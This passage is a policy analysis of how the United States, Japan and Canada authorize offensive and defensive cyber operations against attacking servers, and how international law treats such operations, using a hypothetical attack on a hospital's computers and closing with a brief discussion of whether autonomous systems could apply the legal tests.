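In 2026 officials began to speak more openly about cyber operations as part of conventional war. In January, US forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro in Operation Absolute Resolve. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has acknowledged that Cyber Command took part, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). Its work was meant to help the raiding force get in and out. Sutton called the operation the best example of combining cyber operations with other weapons,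 and pointed out that no American died.

Caracas lost power during the raid, and President Trump and others attributed this to a cyberattack, but the claim is disputed. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reports that experts consulted by CyberScoop thought cyber operations might have contributed, but that the visible physical attacks could explain the outages on their own. The government has not disclosed the method or how long any cyber effect lasted. The raid's success does not show whether it needed the cyber operation, since aircraft and special forces carried out most of the visible operation.

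Cyber Command also took part in Operation Epic Fury, the war with Iran. GovConWire reported that Pentagon officials called it one of the "first movers", which attacked Iranian communications networks. The officials have not said how much of those networks went down or for how long. If the aim was also to reduce Iran's own hacking, the results are not encouraging so far. Sutton told the House in April that it "remains to be seen" what effect the war would have on Iranian cyber operations against the United States. In September, Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* described an apparently extensive campaign, linked to Iran, to get into American water systems and other infrastructure.

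Both were parts of larger campaigns that presidents and cabinets had already decided to fight. In such cases a commander needs cyber forces to act at the right minute, but doesn't need them to decide whether to fight. The hospital example uses authority differently, because an officer would be acting against an unknown attacker under a rule written months before.

### What would count as success

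An operation can be judged by whether the target's server stops, how long the adversary takes to recover, whether the adversary then does less overall, and whether Americans suffer less harm. There is less public evidence for each successive measure. For TrickBot, there is a fair amount on the first two and hardly any reliable evidence on the last.

Cyber Command mostly publishes how many operations it carries out. Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Increasing Operations, Acting Commander Says* quotes a count of more than 6,000 "successful operations" in 2024. Rudd told the House that the command had carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, 25% more than the year before, and expected to exceed that in 2026. Rudd did not break the total down, so a two-month hunt on an ally's network and a brief action against one server may each count as one mission. It is also unclear what made the 2024 operations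 successful. The Department of Defense's *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary* (2023) described a "significant number" of operations to defend forward since 2018 and called its new strategy "grounded in real-world experience".

Sutton's testimony suggests that pressure has not made adversaries attack less. China's state-sponsored groups, which Sutton called "undeterred," have stayed in American infrastructure even after defenders found them. North Korean hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about a third of everything they have ever taken. Criminals now rent out ransomware on an industrial scale.

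This doesn't mean the operations failed. The adversaries have grown, there is more to attack, and AI has made attacking easier, so the losses might have been worse without Cyber Command. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Comparing groups the command has struck with similar groups it has left alone would help, but outsiders don't know which are which. The one reported interruption in operations was far too short to show their effect, if it happened at all. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Secretary of Defense reportedly ordered a one-day pause in offensive operations against Russia in March 2025, but the Pentagon reportedly denied it.

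Secrecy makes it harder to judge whether the delegated authority has worked, and it probably makes the record look better than it is. The command has good reason to hide its operations, because describing one may show the adversary how the command got in. But officials choose which operations to discuss, and they rarely volunteer a failure. Congress can learn more from classified briefings, although even there, counts of operations and individual successes would not show whether the authority has worked.

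In *Rough-and-Ready* (2019), Jason Healey and Neil Jenkins proposed a better way to judge whether a policy works. They would track how an adversary's attacks change in direction and size after the United States adopts the policy, and assess whether the pattern fits a policy that suppresses attacks or one that provokes them. They accept that this may never prove cause and effect, and suggest that intelligence agencies run a classified version with better data. If any agency has done so, the results are not public.

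### The critics and the replies

Healey's larger worry, in *The Implications of Persistent (and Permanent) Engagement in Cyberspace* (2019), is that an adversary may respond to an operation by backing off because attacking now takes more effort, or by hitting back harder because it sees the operation as aggression. Supporters of the doctrine reply that both sides learn the limits through repeated contact, and they point out that no operation has yet led to a war. Healey's point also makes it harder to judge whether the operations work. A government that has not decided in advance what would count as failure can treat any outcome as a reason to continue, reading a fall in attacks as success and a rise as a sign that more pressure is needed.

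Max Smeets, a scholar of military cyber forces, has focused on how defending forward affects allies. An adversary's traffic often runs through servers in friendly countries, as the Islamic State's material did, so defending forward can mean acting inside an ally's borders. In 2019 Smeets raised the worries about trust and intelligence gathering that came up again in the 2022 dispute, and warned that adversaries might deliberately route traffic through allied networks to set allies against each other. But leaving those servers alone would give attackers a safe place to work from. Hunt-forward missions partly solve this problem because the host agrees beforehand, though they are slow to arrange and depend on a willing government. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran, and the Threats* argues that the current expansion will also need allies' cooperation,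 both to gain access and to keep operations from colliding.

Lennart Maschmeyer doubts that cyber operations can achieve much. *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) argues that an attacker has to trade off speed, intensity and control. An attacker who works quickly has less time to learn the target's system, so the effect is likely to be weaker or harder to contain. A strong effect takes longer to prepare and is easier for the victim to notice, while careful control takes time and weakens the effect. Maschmeyer tested this on five Russian-linked operations against Ukraine and found that most achieved little of strategic value.

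Harknett and Smeets answered this kind of skepticism in *Cyber Campaigns and Strategic Outcomes* (2022), arguing that analysts look for results in the wrong place. A ten-year campaign of stealing industrial secrets can change which country leads an industry, even if each theft changes little. That describes China's gains from espionage well, but it applies less easily to disruption, because a thief keeps the stolen designs, whereas TrickBot's operators replaced their servers in a week. For the effects of disruption to accumulate, the attacker has to break things faster than the target can repair them, or make the repairs so tiresome that people quit. There is no public case in which Cyber Command has clearly done either to a state.

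Maschmeyer's argument also implies that predelegation can remove the wait for approval but can't shorten the time it takes to get into a system and understand it. An officer with standing authority to disable the clinic's server within minutes would still need a tool that works on that server and some idea of what else it runs. Without months of preparation, the officer would have to choose between an operation with little effect and one that recklessly risks unintended damage.

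### More demand than supply

Eight years after the military gained its new authority, its officials say it is short of forces and tools. "The demand far exceeds the supply we have," Sutton said at a conference on September 22, 2026, meaning that commanders ask for more cyber operations than the force can deliver. Rudd had told the Senate that the teams meet their readiness standards but are "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". This is roughly what Feaver and Geers suspected in 2017, when they doubted that approval was the bottleneck for serious operations. The delegation may have removed approval as a constraint and made the shortage of forces and tools apparent.

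Demand is rising partly because the mission has changed. Otto reports that Sutton described cyber operations as an integrated tool of warfare that can deny an enemy its data before a physical attack, and no longer just a means of countering hackers. The same teams cannot do both jobs at once, and the Council on Foreign Relations calls it "far from certain" that Cyber Command can support a war while speeding up its separate disruption campaigns. A stretched force may also have to leave targets alone after they recover, and disruption without follow-up had little effect on TrickBot's operators.

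The White House nevertheless asks for more of it in its March 2026 strategy. RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, a set of reactions from a British defense institute, describes the strategy as a major departure that puts preemptive disruption first to make up for the limits of deterrence. That overstates the change, because since 2018 the Pentagon has wanted to stop threats before they reach their targets, though the strategy's tone is more aggressive. Rudd told senators that the strategy "affords additional operational latitude" to cyber forces, but did not explain what new actions it permits.

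The Pentagon's strategy was supposed to fill in the details. In early September 2026, three people familiar with the plan told Defense One they expected it the following week, though two said the date could slip. It had apparently not come out by early December. According to Defense One, the priorities are to build cyber operations into every kind of military campaign, gain an advantage over adversaries and reorganize the force, and a contractor's job advertisement mentions an action plan with about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort. Sutton also promised a "very clear and specific vision" for AI in the cyber force, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported in June, and told the House that AI should take over lower-risk work so people can focus on specialized skills. None of these previews mentions who must approve an operation, or whether the Secretary's delegated authority will extend further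 down the chain of command.

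## How do other democracies authorize active cyber defense?

The United States keeps many of its rules for approving cyber effects operations in a classified memorandum, but Japan and Canada have put theirs in published statutes. In Japan, the police and the military normally need an independent commission's approval before they enter an attacking server. In Canada, the defense minister approves classes of operations for up to a year, with the foreign minister's involvement, and an independent agency reviews the operations afterward.

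### Japan's power to neutralize servers

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed two active cyber defense laws on May 16, 2025. The main law covers incident reporting by infrastructure companies and the government's use of internet traffic data. A companion law, which revises 18 existing laws, authorizes action against servers, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House*. The National Cybersecurity Office's slides on the two laws (2025) cite police figures for 2024 in which 99.4% of observed attack traffic came from foreign addresses. The slides also list a 2022 attack that halted work at a large hospital in Osaka.

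The Cabinet Secretariat's text of the companion law adds an article to the Police Duties Execution Act, right after the article letting officers enter private property when people are in danger. Under the new article, the head of the National Police Agency designates officers with the necessary knowledge and skills. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's outline of the companion bill, these officers may act only if they find communications that are being used, or are suspected of being used, in a cyberattack, and the need to act is urgent because leaving the communications alone would risk grave harm to life, body or property. An officer may then order the administrator of the computer sending the communications to deal with the threat, or do so directly over the network.

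These conditions concern the computer and the danger, so the police do not have to know who the attacker is. The hospital case would probably meet the conditions, because the wiping endangers patients and the commands come from the clinic's server. If the clinic were in Japan, the police could order its administrator to stop the attacker's program. That would be safer than the police entering the server themselves, since the administrator knows what else runs on it. If the server is abroad, only officers of the national agency may act, and they must consult the foreign minister first.

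The prime minister can also order the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to act. The police have the main responsibility, and the Defense Ministry's regulatory assessment (2025) explains that the military must work jointly with them and under the relevant police rules. The ministry's *Why Do the Self-Defense Forces Take Access and Neutralization Measures?* (2025) says the military acts only in cases that need its special capabilities, such as when a highly organized attacker uses unknown software flaws and can hide in a system for a long time.

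Ministers set the policy for larger cases. The National Security Council's guideline on access and neutralization measures (2025) expects the typical target to be a campaign, in which one attacker repeatedly goes after the same organizations or sector with the same methods or infrastructure. The council deliberates on a response policy for the campaign, so that measures against individual servers fit the country's wider security policy. This resembles predelegation for a single operation, but the officers carrying out the policy still need outside approval.

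### The commission and the urgent-case exception

That approval comes from the Cyber Communications Information Oversight Commission, a chair and four members whom the prime minister appoints with the consent of both houses of the Diet. The police and the Self-Defense Forces must obtain it before they act on a server. If special circumstances leave no time to ask, they may act first but must notify the commission promptly afterward. The commission can then make recommendations. These can't undo the operation, though they may improve later ones.

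The exception does not appear to cover consultation with the foreign minister. The Defense Ministry's *What Do the Self-Defense Forces Do in Access and Neutralization Measures?* (2025) says the commission reviews measures beforehand "in principle", but it does not qualify the requirement for prior consultation on servers abroad. The foreign minister must be consulted but has no formal veto, so someone still has to reach the foreign ministry first, even in the middle of the night.

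It is hard to tell how wide the exception is, because the law does not specify how little time the police must have before they can act without asking the commission. Urgency alone cannot be enough, since the police may use the power only when the need is urgent and so would never have to ask. During a campaign that has gone on for weeks, they would usually have time to ask. If the hospital's computers were going down one after another, they would have a strong case for acting first.

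The law allows only measures normally considered necessary to prevent the harm, but it doesn't list forbidden effects. The Police Duties Execution Act also limits all of its powers to the minimum necessary. The government has given examples such as stopping or deleting the attacker's program and changing settings to lock the attacker out. Erasing the clinic's whole disk would be hard to defend under that standard, but an officer could still damage the clinic's records by mistake. Yamaguchi (2025), in *The Introduction of "Active Cyber Defense" and Its Assessment under International Law*, recommends testing measures beforehand to keep their effects within the intended limits. Yamaguchi, a researcher at the Defense Ministry's institute, also wants graduated plans for different kinds of attack and enough disclosure to justify operations to other countries.

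Critics, including Japan Press Weekly, which reflects the views of the Japanese Communist Party, object that the police can enter and neutralize servers without a court warrant. The commission partly fills the role of a judge, since it is independent and can refuse approval. But in urgent cases, where officers are most likely to make mistakes, they can act without its prior approval.

Japan's power to neutralize servers took effect on October 1, 2026. A senior government figure told TV Asahi (2026) that it was comparable, in cyberspace, to the ability to strike enemy bases. The power to collect and act on communications data will not begin until November 23, 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Until then, Japanese officers may enter attacking servers but will lack one of the main new tools for finding them, so they will have to rely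 on victims' reports, their own investigations and allies. Recorded Future, a security company, expects the main practical constraint to be connecting clues from different victims quickly enough to recognize a campaign.

### Canada's ministerial authorizations

Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), gained the power to conduct cyber operations of its own in August 2019. The Government of Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019) divides these operations into defensive and active. Defensive operations protect federal systems and any others the defense minister has designated as important, which now include government systems in Latvia, Lithuania and Ukraine. Active operations disrupt or influence foreign people, groups or states in matters of international affairs, defense or security. CSE can conduct active operations even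 when there has been no cyberattack, so "active operations" covers more than active defense.

Both kinds of operation need the defense minister's authorization, and the minister must personally decide on a written application from CSE's chief. For a defensive operation, the defense minister must first consult the foreign minister. For an active one, the foreign minister must request the authorization or consent to it. The foreign minister can do this orally if necessary but must then confirm it in writing. The defense minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that the activities are reasonable and proportionate and that nothing else could reasonably achieve the objective.

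An authorization may cover "classes of activities" and last up to a year. Under the Act, the minister can cancel it at any time but cannot extend it, so CSE has to apply again every year. If an important fact in the application changes, CSE's chief must tell the minister as soon as feasible.

CSE must not cause death or bodily harm, intentionally or through criminal negligence, or willfully try to obstruct justice or democracy. It also may not direct operations at Canadians, anyone in Canada or infrastructure there. These prohibitions are clearer than Japan's general standard, but they don't cover damage to property and data. CSE could wipe the clinic's appointment records without violating these prohibitions, as long as nobody was hurt and the clinic was outside Canada. The proportionality test might rule that out, but the minister applies it to the authorization, perhaps months before anyone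 has heard of the clinic. Employees who act reasonably under an authorization are also immune from civil and criminal liability in Canada.

Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE) receives few ministerial authorizations for cyber operations. Malone and Rudolph (2025), in *How Often Is CSE Receiving Ministerial Authorization*, counted one authorization a year for defensive operations from 2019 to 2023. Authorizations for active operations rose from one a year in 2019 and 2020 to two in 2021 and three a year in 2022 and 2023. The *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026* also lists one defensive and three active authorizations.

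However, each authorization can support several operations. In the same year, CSE acted against ten major ransomware groups at once. In one active operation, it disabled the infrastructure of a group behind more than 25 incidents in Canada, some of them in health care, and deleted stolen data offered for sale. It also disrupted foreign brokers of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. In a defensive operation, it targeted the infrastructure behind a phishing campaign against federal institutions. CSE reports all these operations as successes but doesn't say how long the effects lasted.

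Canada's ministers grant standing authority rather than approving each operation, and people several levels below them decide when to use it. In its first review, *Communications Security Establishment's Governance of Active and Defensive Cyber Operations*, the independent National Security and Intelligence Review Agency reported that groups of directors and directors general within CSE assessed the plans, at a level that depended on the risk. A director then approved a further operational document, and CSE said it might delegate that step to a manager.

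### What the Canadian reviews found

The review agency's main complaint was that the first authorizations were too broad. They typically identified the target only as a "foreign actor", and one permitted class of activity, interfering with elements of the global information infrastructure, could cover "nearly any activity conducted in cyberspace". CSE's applications gave the minister more specific examples of techniques, but CSE was free to go beyond them once the minister approved the request, because only the authorization itself has legal force.

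The agency also found no threshold separating an active operation from a preemptive defensive one. The distinction matters because only active operations need the foreign minister's consent. PPD-20 had a similar weakness because it classified operations as defensive based on their purpose. The agency recommended that CSE define its activities, techniques and targets more precisely, and CSE accepted this in its published response. The agency also wanted each operation assessed for compliance with international law.

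NSIRA's *Review of Communications Security Establishment (CSE)'s Active and Defensive Cyber Operations* examined the operations themselves, including four in depth. It found that they were lawful and that CSE had improved its planning. But CSE's applications to the minister still lacked information needed for a fully informed decision, which is a serious problem because the system relies so heavily on that one minister's judgment. For example, the applications did not clearly explain how a cyber operation could lead CSE to collect information under a separate authorization.

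### Speed and checks compared

Canada's law offers some evidence of what independent approval adds. When CSE wants to collect foreign intelligence, or to protect a network by gathering information from it, the minister's authorization takes effect only after the Intelligence Commissioner, an independent official, approves it. Cyber operations need no such approval. Malone and Rudolph show that the commissioner scrutinizes these authorizations. In 2023 the commissioner approved each of the three foreign intelligence authorizations only in part, finding that they lacked detail and criticizing their use of a catch-all clause. The Act's section on cyber operations has a nearly identical clause, but an outside body can object to the use of that clause only after the authorization is in force.

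This makes Canada faster when an attack fits an existing authorization. CSE staff could act against the clinic's server without contacting a minister if the hospital's systems were already designated and the authorization covered the technique. If the authorization did not cover the technique, CSE would have to apply in writing and involve both ministers, even in an emergency. The Act lets the minister issue five-day emergency authorizations on an oral request and without the commissioner's approval, but only for intelligence and cybersecurity work. The need for a new application gives ministers and CSE a reason to write broad authorizations, which the review agency complained about.

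Japan grants a narrower permission and makes officers justify an action once they know which server they want to enter. The commission can then ask who owns the server and what else runs on it, which no Canadian minister can know a year ahead. This review delays ordinary operations, and urgent ones go ahead without the only independent check beforehand. PPD-20's emergency clause similarly let the Secretary of Defense act without prior approval, but the approval skipped was the president's rather than an outside body's.

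Neither country tells the public much about individual operations. CSE's chief must report to the minister within 90 days after an authorization expires, and the review agency gets a copy, but Malone and Rudolph found that none of these reports had been made public. When they requested the 2024 reports under Canada's access to information law, they received heavily redacted documents. The Act also requires a public annual report but doesn't specify its contents, so CSE chooses what to disclose, although it has disclosed more over time. Japan's commission must report to the Diet every year, and the lower house amended the bill to specify what the report must cover. The commission's first figures on urgent cases, if it publishes them, will show how often officers acted without prior approval.

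## What does international law allow a state to do to an attacking system?

Japan's and Canada's statutes can make an operation lawful at home, but they don't determine whether it violates the rights of the country where the server is located. If a government unit entered the clinic's server to protect the hospital, the clinic's country could object that the unit had violated its sovereignty. The acting government would then have to show either that it had broken no rule or that international law excused the breach. Permission from the clinic's country would be the safest basis for acting. Without it, the best argument would probably be necessity, a narrow excuse for emergencies, because countermeasures and self-defense are poorly suited to this case.

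Lawyers work mainly from two texts, and neither is a treaty. The UN International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out when a state is responsible for a breach of international law and what can excuse the breach. States regard much of the text as customary law, which binds them without a treaty. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) applies international law to cyber operations. A group of experts wrote it at the invitation of NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia, and it is influential but not legally binding.

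Governments have also been publishing their views. Kułaga's *Mapping the Position* (2024) counted statements on sovereignty in cyberspace from 27 individual states and a joint one from the 55 members of the African Union. Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea released statements in 2025, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. Court rulings on cyber operations between states are still lacking, so these statements provide much of the evidence for how the law applies.

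The grounds below are open only to states. The hospital's own staff could not invoke them and would answer to domestic computer crime law.

### Does entering a server violate sovereignty?

Settled law prohibits a state from using force against another state or coercing it in matters it is free to decide, such as its elections. Stopping one program on a clinic's server would be unlikely to do either, because the effects would be nothing like a bomb's and nobody would be trying to force a decision on the clinic's government. Whether the intrusion would still violate sovereignty is disputed.

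*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024) describes two views of sovereignty. The larger group of states, which includes France, Germany, the Netherlands, Austria, Finland, Switzerland, the Czech Republic, New Zealand and Iran, treats sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can violate even if it breaks no other rule. Britain treats sovereignty as a principle behind other rules, so an operation is unlawful only if it amounts to force or coercive intervention. On the British view, the unit could enter the clinic's server, and probably delete the attacker's program, without needing a legal justification.

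The larger camp disagrees about how much intrusion violates sovereignty. The Cyber Law Toolkit, an online database of national positions, quotes France as counting "any unauthorised penetration" of its systems, and Iran has said something similar. The African Union's 2024 position also rejects a minimum threshold of harm. New Zealand's 2020 statement holds that not every unauthorized intrusion is a violation, and the Czech Republic says the same of operations that have effects abroad. Most states in this camp agree that causing physical damage or injury violates sovereignty, as does undermining a government's functions. If the unit only looked around the clinic's server to study the attacker's tools, it would violate sovereignty on the French view but perhaps not on New Zealand's. Wiping the clinic's appointment records falls between intrusion alone and physical damage, since it harms the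 clinic without physically damaging anything.

The United States has avoided a firm position. A 2017 Defense Department memorandum took a view like Britain's, but Haataja writes that the country has since moved away from it. The US statement in the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021) says that remote operations on computers in another state's territory are not automatically unlawful, most clearly when they have little or no effect there. It adds that some operations without consent could violate international law even without force or coercion, but does not say which. This leaves room for Cyber Command to operate in foreign networks, as defending forward requires, while still letting the United States object to what others do in American ones.

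### Consent and retorsion

Consent from the state where the server is located removes the problem, as long as the operation stays within what that state agreed to. A decision-maker has to know which country that is, who can speak for its government, and which steps the permission covers. Permission to copy the attacker's tools, for example, would not cover deleting them. The clinic's own agreement would help in practice, but a private clinic probably cannot waive its country's rights.

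In the hospital case, asking the clinic's government may also be the quickest way to get a safe result, because it could have somebody unplug the server or let the unit in. The practical obstacle is that the hospital's government has to find an official who is awake and willing to decide. Hunt-forward teams avoid this problem by getting the host's agreement before they travel.

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no international obligation, such as imposing sanctions or expelling a diplomat. A state can use it against any hostile conduct, lawful or not, without proving who was responsible or matching the response to the injury. Stroppa, in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, gives examples that correspond to the milder forms of active defense: blocking traffic from another state, watching intruders through a honeypot,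 and slowing their operations. Another example is sending warnings to foreign operatives, as Cyber Command did before the 2018 election.

The hospital's government could therefore block the clinic's server or feed the attacker false files, whoever the attacker is. It could enter the server as an act of retorsion only if entry broke no rule of international law, which depends on the disputed question of sovereignty. Stroppa suggests that breaking in only to gather information might qualify, because most scholars regard peacetime espionage as lawful, but that damaging data or systems probably would not.

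### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, but that a state may take to make another state stop its own unlawful act or repair the harm. The UN articles attach several conditions:

- Another state must have committed a wrongful act that injured the state responding. A decision-maker has to know what happened, which obligation it breached and which state is responsible.
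- The response must be directed at that state and aim to bring it back into compliance, not to punish it.
- The injured state must first call on the other to stop. It must also give notice of its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate, though it may skip this second step when urgent measures are necessary to preserve its rights.
- The response must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights involved.
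- It must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.
- It may not involve the use of force or violate fundamental human rights.

If the clinic's own government were attacking the hospital, these conditions would allow the unit to suspend the attacker's program after saving a copy of it. That would be proportionate to the destruction of a hospital's data and easy to reverse. Erasing the whole disk would be hard to justify, because the unit could not restore any patient records it had not copied.

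States interpret some of the conditions differently. Under the articles, a state acting urgently may skip giving notice and offering to negotiate, but it must still demand that the other state stop. Stroppa concludes that a system that responded to an attack immediately, without a demand, might act unlawfully even in an emergency. The American statement appears to waive the demand when urgent action is needed. Canada says that state practice still has to define what notification means in cyberspace, and Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024) finds more generally that neither practice nor case law has defined the conditions in detail. A demand also warns the attacker, who can move to another server while it is being delivered.

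States also disagree about mistakes. The United States holds that a state judges the facts for itself, does not need absolute certainty and must act reasonably. The Czech Republic also asks for a reasonable assessment, but warns that an injured state that gets it wrong may itself commit a wrongful act. The International Law Commission's commentary takes the stricter view that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If that is right, careful work by the unit would not make a countermeasure against the wrong country lawful.

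In the hospital case, the attacker hijacked the clinic's server, so the clinic's country is probably a bystander. A countermeasure excuses a breach only toward the state that committed the original wrong. If investigators proved that another country's intelligence service was wiping the hospital's computers, the hospital's government could take countermeasures against that country, for example by disrupting the service's own servers. It would still have to respect the sovereignty of the clinic's country. The law tolerates indirect harm to outsiders, such as a company that loses business when a trade agreement lapses. But entering a server in a bystander country breaches an obligation owed directly to that country, at least for states that regard entry as a violation.

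### Criminals and due diligence

If a criminal gang was attacking the hospital for its own purposes, there might be no state to take countermeasures against. International law attributes private hackers' conduct to a state when they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or when the state later adopts their conduct as its own. A gang's attacks are not attributed to a government that merely leaves the gang alone. This matters because many attacks on hospitals come from ransomware gangs. Chatham House uses the example of the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, whose president declared a national emergency and sought technical help from Microsoft, the United States, Israel and Spain.

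Trying to find out who is responsible for an attack can itself create legal problems. In the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 05*, a victim state asks the suspected state for cooperation, gets none, and breaks into its networks. The victim needs evidence of state involvement to justify a countermeasure, but it learns that military personnel took part in some of the attacks only through this intrusion.

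A state can also be held responsible under the principle of due diligence, which requires that it not knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states. Australia says in the UN compendium that a state should take reasonable steps to stop a wrongful act coming from or passing through its territory if it knows about the act and is able to stop it. Australia accepts that no state can prevent all malicious use of the computers on its soil. The clinic's country does not know about the hijacking, so it would have done nothing wrong so far.

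That could change if the hospital's government gave the clinic's government the server's address and the clinic's government refused to help. The refusal could count as a wrongful act, and the hospital's government could then take countermeasures directly against the clinic's country. The countermeasures would have to be proportionate to the failure to help, which is a lesser wrong than attacking a hospital. Australia's wording raises a further difficulty because it uses the term "internationally wrongful act", which a gang acting alone does not normally commit.

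Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is binding. The United States says it has not found the state practice and sense of legal obligation needed to establish a general duty. Yet it also says that a state notified of harmful activity "must take reasonable steps" to address it. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the second may express only a political expectation. Even where the duty exists, the clinic's government must have time to respond before anyone can accuse it of a breach. Relying on due diligence therefore suits a campaign lasting weeks better than an attack lasting hours.

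### Necessity

The plea of necessity doesn't depend on anyone having done wrong. In 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British territorial waters and spilled oil that threatened the English coast. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil, even though the ship's owner, like the owner of the clinic's server, had not meant any harm. No state protested. Britain gave no legal justification, but the International Law Commission cited the episode in support of the plea.

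Under Article 25 of the UN articles, a state can plead necessity to excuse a breach only if the breach is the sole way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the emergency or if the obligation it wants to breach rules out the plea. The International Court of Justice accepted the plea in principle in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, but rejected Hungary's use of it. The court added that the state invoking necessity is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met.

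The plea of necessity is very useful for cyber operations because it does not require attribution, so a state can invoke it against a gang or an unknown attacker. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Plea of necessity* quotes Germany's 2021 position that necessity may, under narrow circumstances, permit "active counter-operations" even when countermeasures and self-defense are unavailable. France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the Czech Republic have also included the plea in their positions. Stroppa's list does not include the United States or Britain.

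The hospital's government would have to establish several facts before relying on necessity:

| Condition | What the government must know | When the plea would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Essential interest | Whether losing the hospital would seriously harm public health | Other hospitals can take the patients safely |
| Grave and imminent peril | That the wiping is under way and threatens care | The hospital has lost only its billing records |
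| Only way | That blocking, disconnecting and asking the clinic's country will not work in time | Pulling the hospital's network cable would stop the damage |
| No serious harm to the other state's essential interests | What else runs on the clinic's server | The server also dispatches the region's ambulances |
| No substantial contribution | Whether the government helped to cause the emergency | A state hospital ignored repeated warnings about the flaw the attacker used |

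The third condition is the hardest to meet. A lawful alternative rules out the plea even if it costs more or is less convenient, so the hospital may have to disconnect its network and work on paper. The plea would also fail if the wiping program could finish without further commands from the clinic's server. But suppose the attacker is choosing each new target through the clinic's server, and blocking has failed because the commands keep arriving by other routes. Suppose also that disconnecting would shut down intensive care and that the clinic's government does not answer. Suspending the attacker's program would then be defensible, but deleting everything on the server would go further than the emergency required.

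Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021), in *The Plea of Necessity*, argue that necessity often gives states a more defensible basis than the alternatives for responding to serious cyber operations, but accept that it has limits and ambiguities. Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, is more critical of how the *Tallinn Manual* treats the plea and is concerned about misperception and escalation. That concern is reasonable, because a state can plead necessity even when the attacker is unknown and the server's owner is innocent, which makes the plea useful here but also easy to abuse. Governments would need to keep the exception narrow, and they have little case law to guide them.

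### Self-defense

A state may use force in self-defense only against an armed attack. The International Court of Justice reserves that term for the gravest uses of force and judges gravity by "scale and effects". Cyber operations that kill or seriously injure people or cause significant physical destruction are the clearest cases. The United States sets a lower threshold, holding that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right, as the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Self-defence* explains. Stroppa found that no state or international organization had yet publicly called a cyber operation an armed attack.

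Erasing a hospital's records would probably not justify self-defense unless patients were dying or about to die as a result. Even then, governments might disagree about whether the attack or failures in staffing and backups had caused the deaths. A decision-maker would also need to know who the attacker was, because the traditional view allows self-defense only against attacks by states. Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and the United States, however, also accept it against non-state groups.

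The clinic's location in another state creates another difficulty. Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts thought a victim state could use force against a non-state attacker on another state's territory if that state was unable or unwilling to stop the attack. A minority required the state's consent or authorization from the UN Security Council. The victim could not easily call the clinic's government unwilling before anyone had asked it to act, but could argue that it was unable to act within minutes.

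Any force must also be necessary and proportionate, and the state must report it to the Security Council. The United States says that a state should first consider whether passive defenses, or active ones short of force, would be enough. Suspending a program on the clinic's server falls short of force, so if that would stop the wiping, the government would not need the heavier measures that self-defense allows. If the attack were part of an armed conflict, the law of war would apply too, and its protection of medical facilities could cover the clinic as well as the hospital.

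### Can an order written in advance meet these tests?

International law holds a state responsible for its officers' acts whether or not a minister approved each one. The lawfulness of an operation therefore depends on whether the facts satisfied the legal test when it took place, not on whether it was delegated or approved at a high level. An official writing an order months ahead can establish some of those facts but has to leave others to whoever carries out the order.

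| Ground | What an order can settle in advance | What someone must establish during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | An agreement with a partner country on permitted steps | That the server is in that country and the step falls within the agreement |
| Retorsion | Almost everything, if the measures stay on the defender's own network | That the measure breaks no obligation |
| Countermeasures | Reversible techniques, and perhaps a demand to a state that keeps attacking | Which state is responsible, that the target does not belong to a third country's network, and that the response fits the injury |
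| Necessity | Which services count as essential and which techniques are allowed | That the peril is real, nothing lawful would work in time, and the target supports nothing vital |
| Self-defense | Who may use force and the maximum permitted | How grave the attack is, who is behind it, and that nothing milder would stop it |

An order can therefore be lawful if it requires the person on duty to check the facts in the right-hand column. An order to disable any server issuing destructive commands to a hospital doesn't require those checks, so it would produce a lawful result only by chance.

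Autonomous systems face the same tests without a person on duty. Stroppa concludes that they cannot yet judge whether an act was unlawful, attribute it to a state or weigh proportionality, and that states should use them only for acts of retorsion. This conclusion rests partly on the claim that nobody can write qualitative judgments into a computer program, which is weaker now that AI agents can weigh conflicting reports in ordinary language. But agents still lack information they need for these judgments. An agent watching traffic from the clinic's server cannot see whether the attacker works for an intelligence service, and it may not discover the patient records until it is already inside the server.

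Stroppa also suggests that a system could gain access to an adversary's network automatically and then wait for the state to decide what to do, which would leave the more damaging step to a human. But France and others would regard the access itself as a violation, so waiting for a human decision would not remove the legal risk.

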